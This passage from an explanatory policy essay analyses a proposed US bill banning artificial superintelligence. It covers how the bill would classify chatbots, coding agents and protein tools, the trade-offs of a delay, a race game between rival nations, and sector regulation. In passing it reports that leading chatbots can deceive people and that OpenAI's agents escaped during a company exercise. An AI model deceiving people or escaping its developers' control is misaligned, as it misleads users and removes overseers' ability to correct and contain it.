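| Driverless car | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| AlphaFold | No | Debatable, since protein predictions have many uses | No |
| Biological tool that RAND rated "Red" | No | Possibly, if it helps with weapon design | Probably not |
| Coding agent built on a leading model | Debatable | Probably, because it speeds up AI research | Yes |
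| Leading chatbot | Debatable | Probably, because it can deceive people | Yes |

Whether protein models would be legal under the bill depends largely on the meaning of "uplift", its term for helping someone design a weapon. AlphaFold can help a biologist understand a toxin as well as a medicine, so if any contribution counted, a court could find that AlphaFold provides uplift. If the tool had to make weapon design substantially easier, AlphaFold would probably be legal and some specialised virus tools would not. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs, so he presumably prefers the second reading.

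Coding agents already seem to meet the test for accelerating research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI's contribution to research. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic had said it might soon reach its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already reached it.

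Leading chatbots are the hardest systems to classify under the main definition. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said its new model, Astra, could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. A system like that might well meet the summary's standard of matching people across a broad range of tasks. The introduced text instead requires it to beat people in most domains. Whether it does depends on how a court counts domains and whether it compares the system with an average person or an expert. The court might never have to decide, because a single precursor trait would make the system illegal.

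The bill therefore separates systems mainly by dangerous ability, regardless of whether they are broad or narrow. This is sensible for preventing disasters, but it gives narrow AI no general protection or preference.

### Drawing a legal line through a matter of degree

Breadth has no natural threshold, and the choice of tasks to test can affect whether an AI counts as general. Suppose an AI beats people at 90% of tasks involving text and code but only 10% of tasks that require judging people or physical surroundings. If a regulator's list has 60 tasks of the first kind and 40 of the second, the AI wins at 58 out of 100 and is banned. If the proportions are reversed, it wins at only 42 and stays legal.

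Laws often set limits on things that vary by degree, such as speed or blood alcohol. The limits are somewhat arbitrary, but drivers can know in advance whether they are over them. A limit on computing has the same advantage, although the amount of computing is only a rough measure of danger. Regulators could use the limit to decide which systems to examine, then base the final decision on tests. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes another Senate bill that would require such testing before deployment and fine developers who don't comply at least $1 million a day. Testing would let officials learn from each case, but it could not prove that a dangerous ability was absent.

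The introduced bill may cover present models, and its sponsors can hardly call that an oversight, since their own announcement said that such models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If today's systems are too dangerous, a law that covers them is working as intended. But it would also put people who possess them at risk of prosecution, which the public might not expect from a ban on superintelligence. Clearer wording could separate a ban on future systems from a pause on present ones, and let Congress vote on each.

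In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports part of that package. He wants a federal AI agency and can imagine a pause lasting several years, but he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far.

### What the world might give up

A permanent ban could mean giving up large benefits if general AI turned out to be safe. Sytsma's comparison of Agent World and Tool World gives a rough idea of the loss, although Aguirre would allow general chatbots that Tool World leaves out. Aguirre replies that people who wait can still build AGI once they know how to control it, but may never regain control if they build it too early and lose it.

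Delaying AGI would also harm people it could have saved in the meantime. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI could prevent a tenth of these deaths, a ten-year delay would result in about 60 million deaths that could have been prevented. Human extinction would kill more than 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Someone who believes the danger is much smaller than that, or that ten more years of research would not reduce it, has a reasonable case against the delay.

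This argument supports a long pause better than a permanent ban. An international agreement could raise Aguirre's limit, and his approval process would allow a system that came with a convincing guarantee. The Sanders and Casar bill has no such route for superintelligence, so a future Congress would have to change the law to allow it.

### Rival countries

Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement because they fear that China would continue and gain a decisive advantage. President Trump expressed a similar view of the contest in September 2026, when he told the UN General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins. He also rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

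Aguirre answers that nobody wins a race to build something uncontrollable. The strength of this answer depends on the chance of disaster. Suppose two countries each decide whether to race. The winner gains 10 points and the loser loses 10, while a disaster takes 100 points from each country. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and the chance of disaster is p. If only one races, it can be more careful, so the chance of disaster is p/2.

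| What your country and its rival do | Your average result if p is 10% | Your average result if p is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | −10 | −30 |
| You race, the rival stops | 4.5 | −6.5 |
| You stop, the rival races | −14.5 | −23.5 |
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |

If the chance that developers lose control is 10%, your country does better by racing whatever the rival does. Both countries would still be better off if both stopped, so they need an agreement that each can check. At 30%, your country does better by stopping even if the rival continues. With these numbers, stopping alone becomes the better choice at about 18%. The dispute over a unilateral ban is therefore partly about how likely developers are to lose control, and governments that disagree about this may reject the same treaty for opposite reasons.

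Large training runs are easier to monitor than most research because they need so many advanced chips. Aguirre proposes security mechanisms inside the chips, and the bill would have the United States use export controls and seek international agreements. These measures would become less effective if developers learned to build dangerous systems with much less computing. It would also be harder to check what a model can do than how many chips trained it.

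The United States and China have agreed on little that would restrict AI development. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said that AI should always remain under human control. None of this limits how general or capable a system may be. The incident channel could, however, help the two governments learn whether they face the same dangers.

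### Regulating how people use AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the main assumption behind these bans. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly, but over decades. Companies must turn a new method into useful products, and then people and organisations must change how they work. They expect this process to leave time for ordinary regulation, and doubt that policy should be based on the prospect of a sudden leap to uncontrollable superintelligence.

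Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model often lacks the information needed to prevent misuse. A request for a persuasive email does not show whether the person plans to advertise a product or steal passwords, but an email provider can see that thousands of strangers have received the same suspicious link. They would therefore put most defences where the harm occurs, such as in email filters and bank security, and make society better able to withstand attacks. They warn that restricting powerful models to a few licensed companies would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those models leaked.

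This approach suits narrow AI well. Transport officials can set rules for driverless cars, and medical regulators can require evidence for a tuberculosis test, without deciding how general either system is. They could apply the same rules to a general model that did the same task.

Events since 2025 have weakened the case for relying on sector regulators alone. The rapid growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue in 2026 suggests that some businesses adopt general AI quickly, although revenue does not measure how much their work has changed. The escape of OpenAI's agents is a more direct challenge because it happened during a company's own exercise, before any customer had used the agents for a job that a transport or medical regulator would oversee. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary security measures, such as tighter permissions and better monitoring, would have stopped it.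 A law could require those measures inside laboratories without banning general AI, but officials would then have to inspect systems during development as well as after release.
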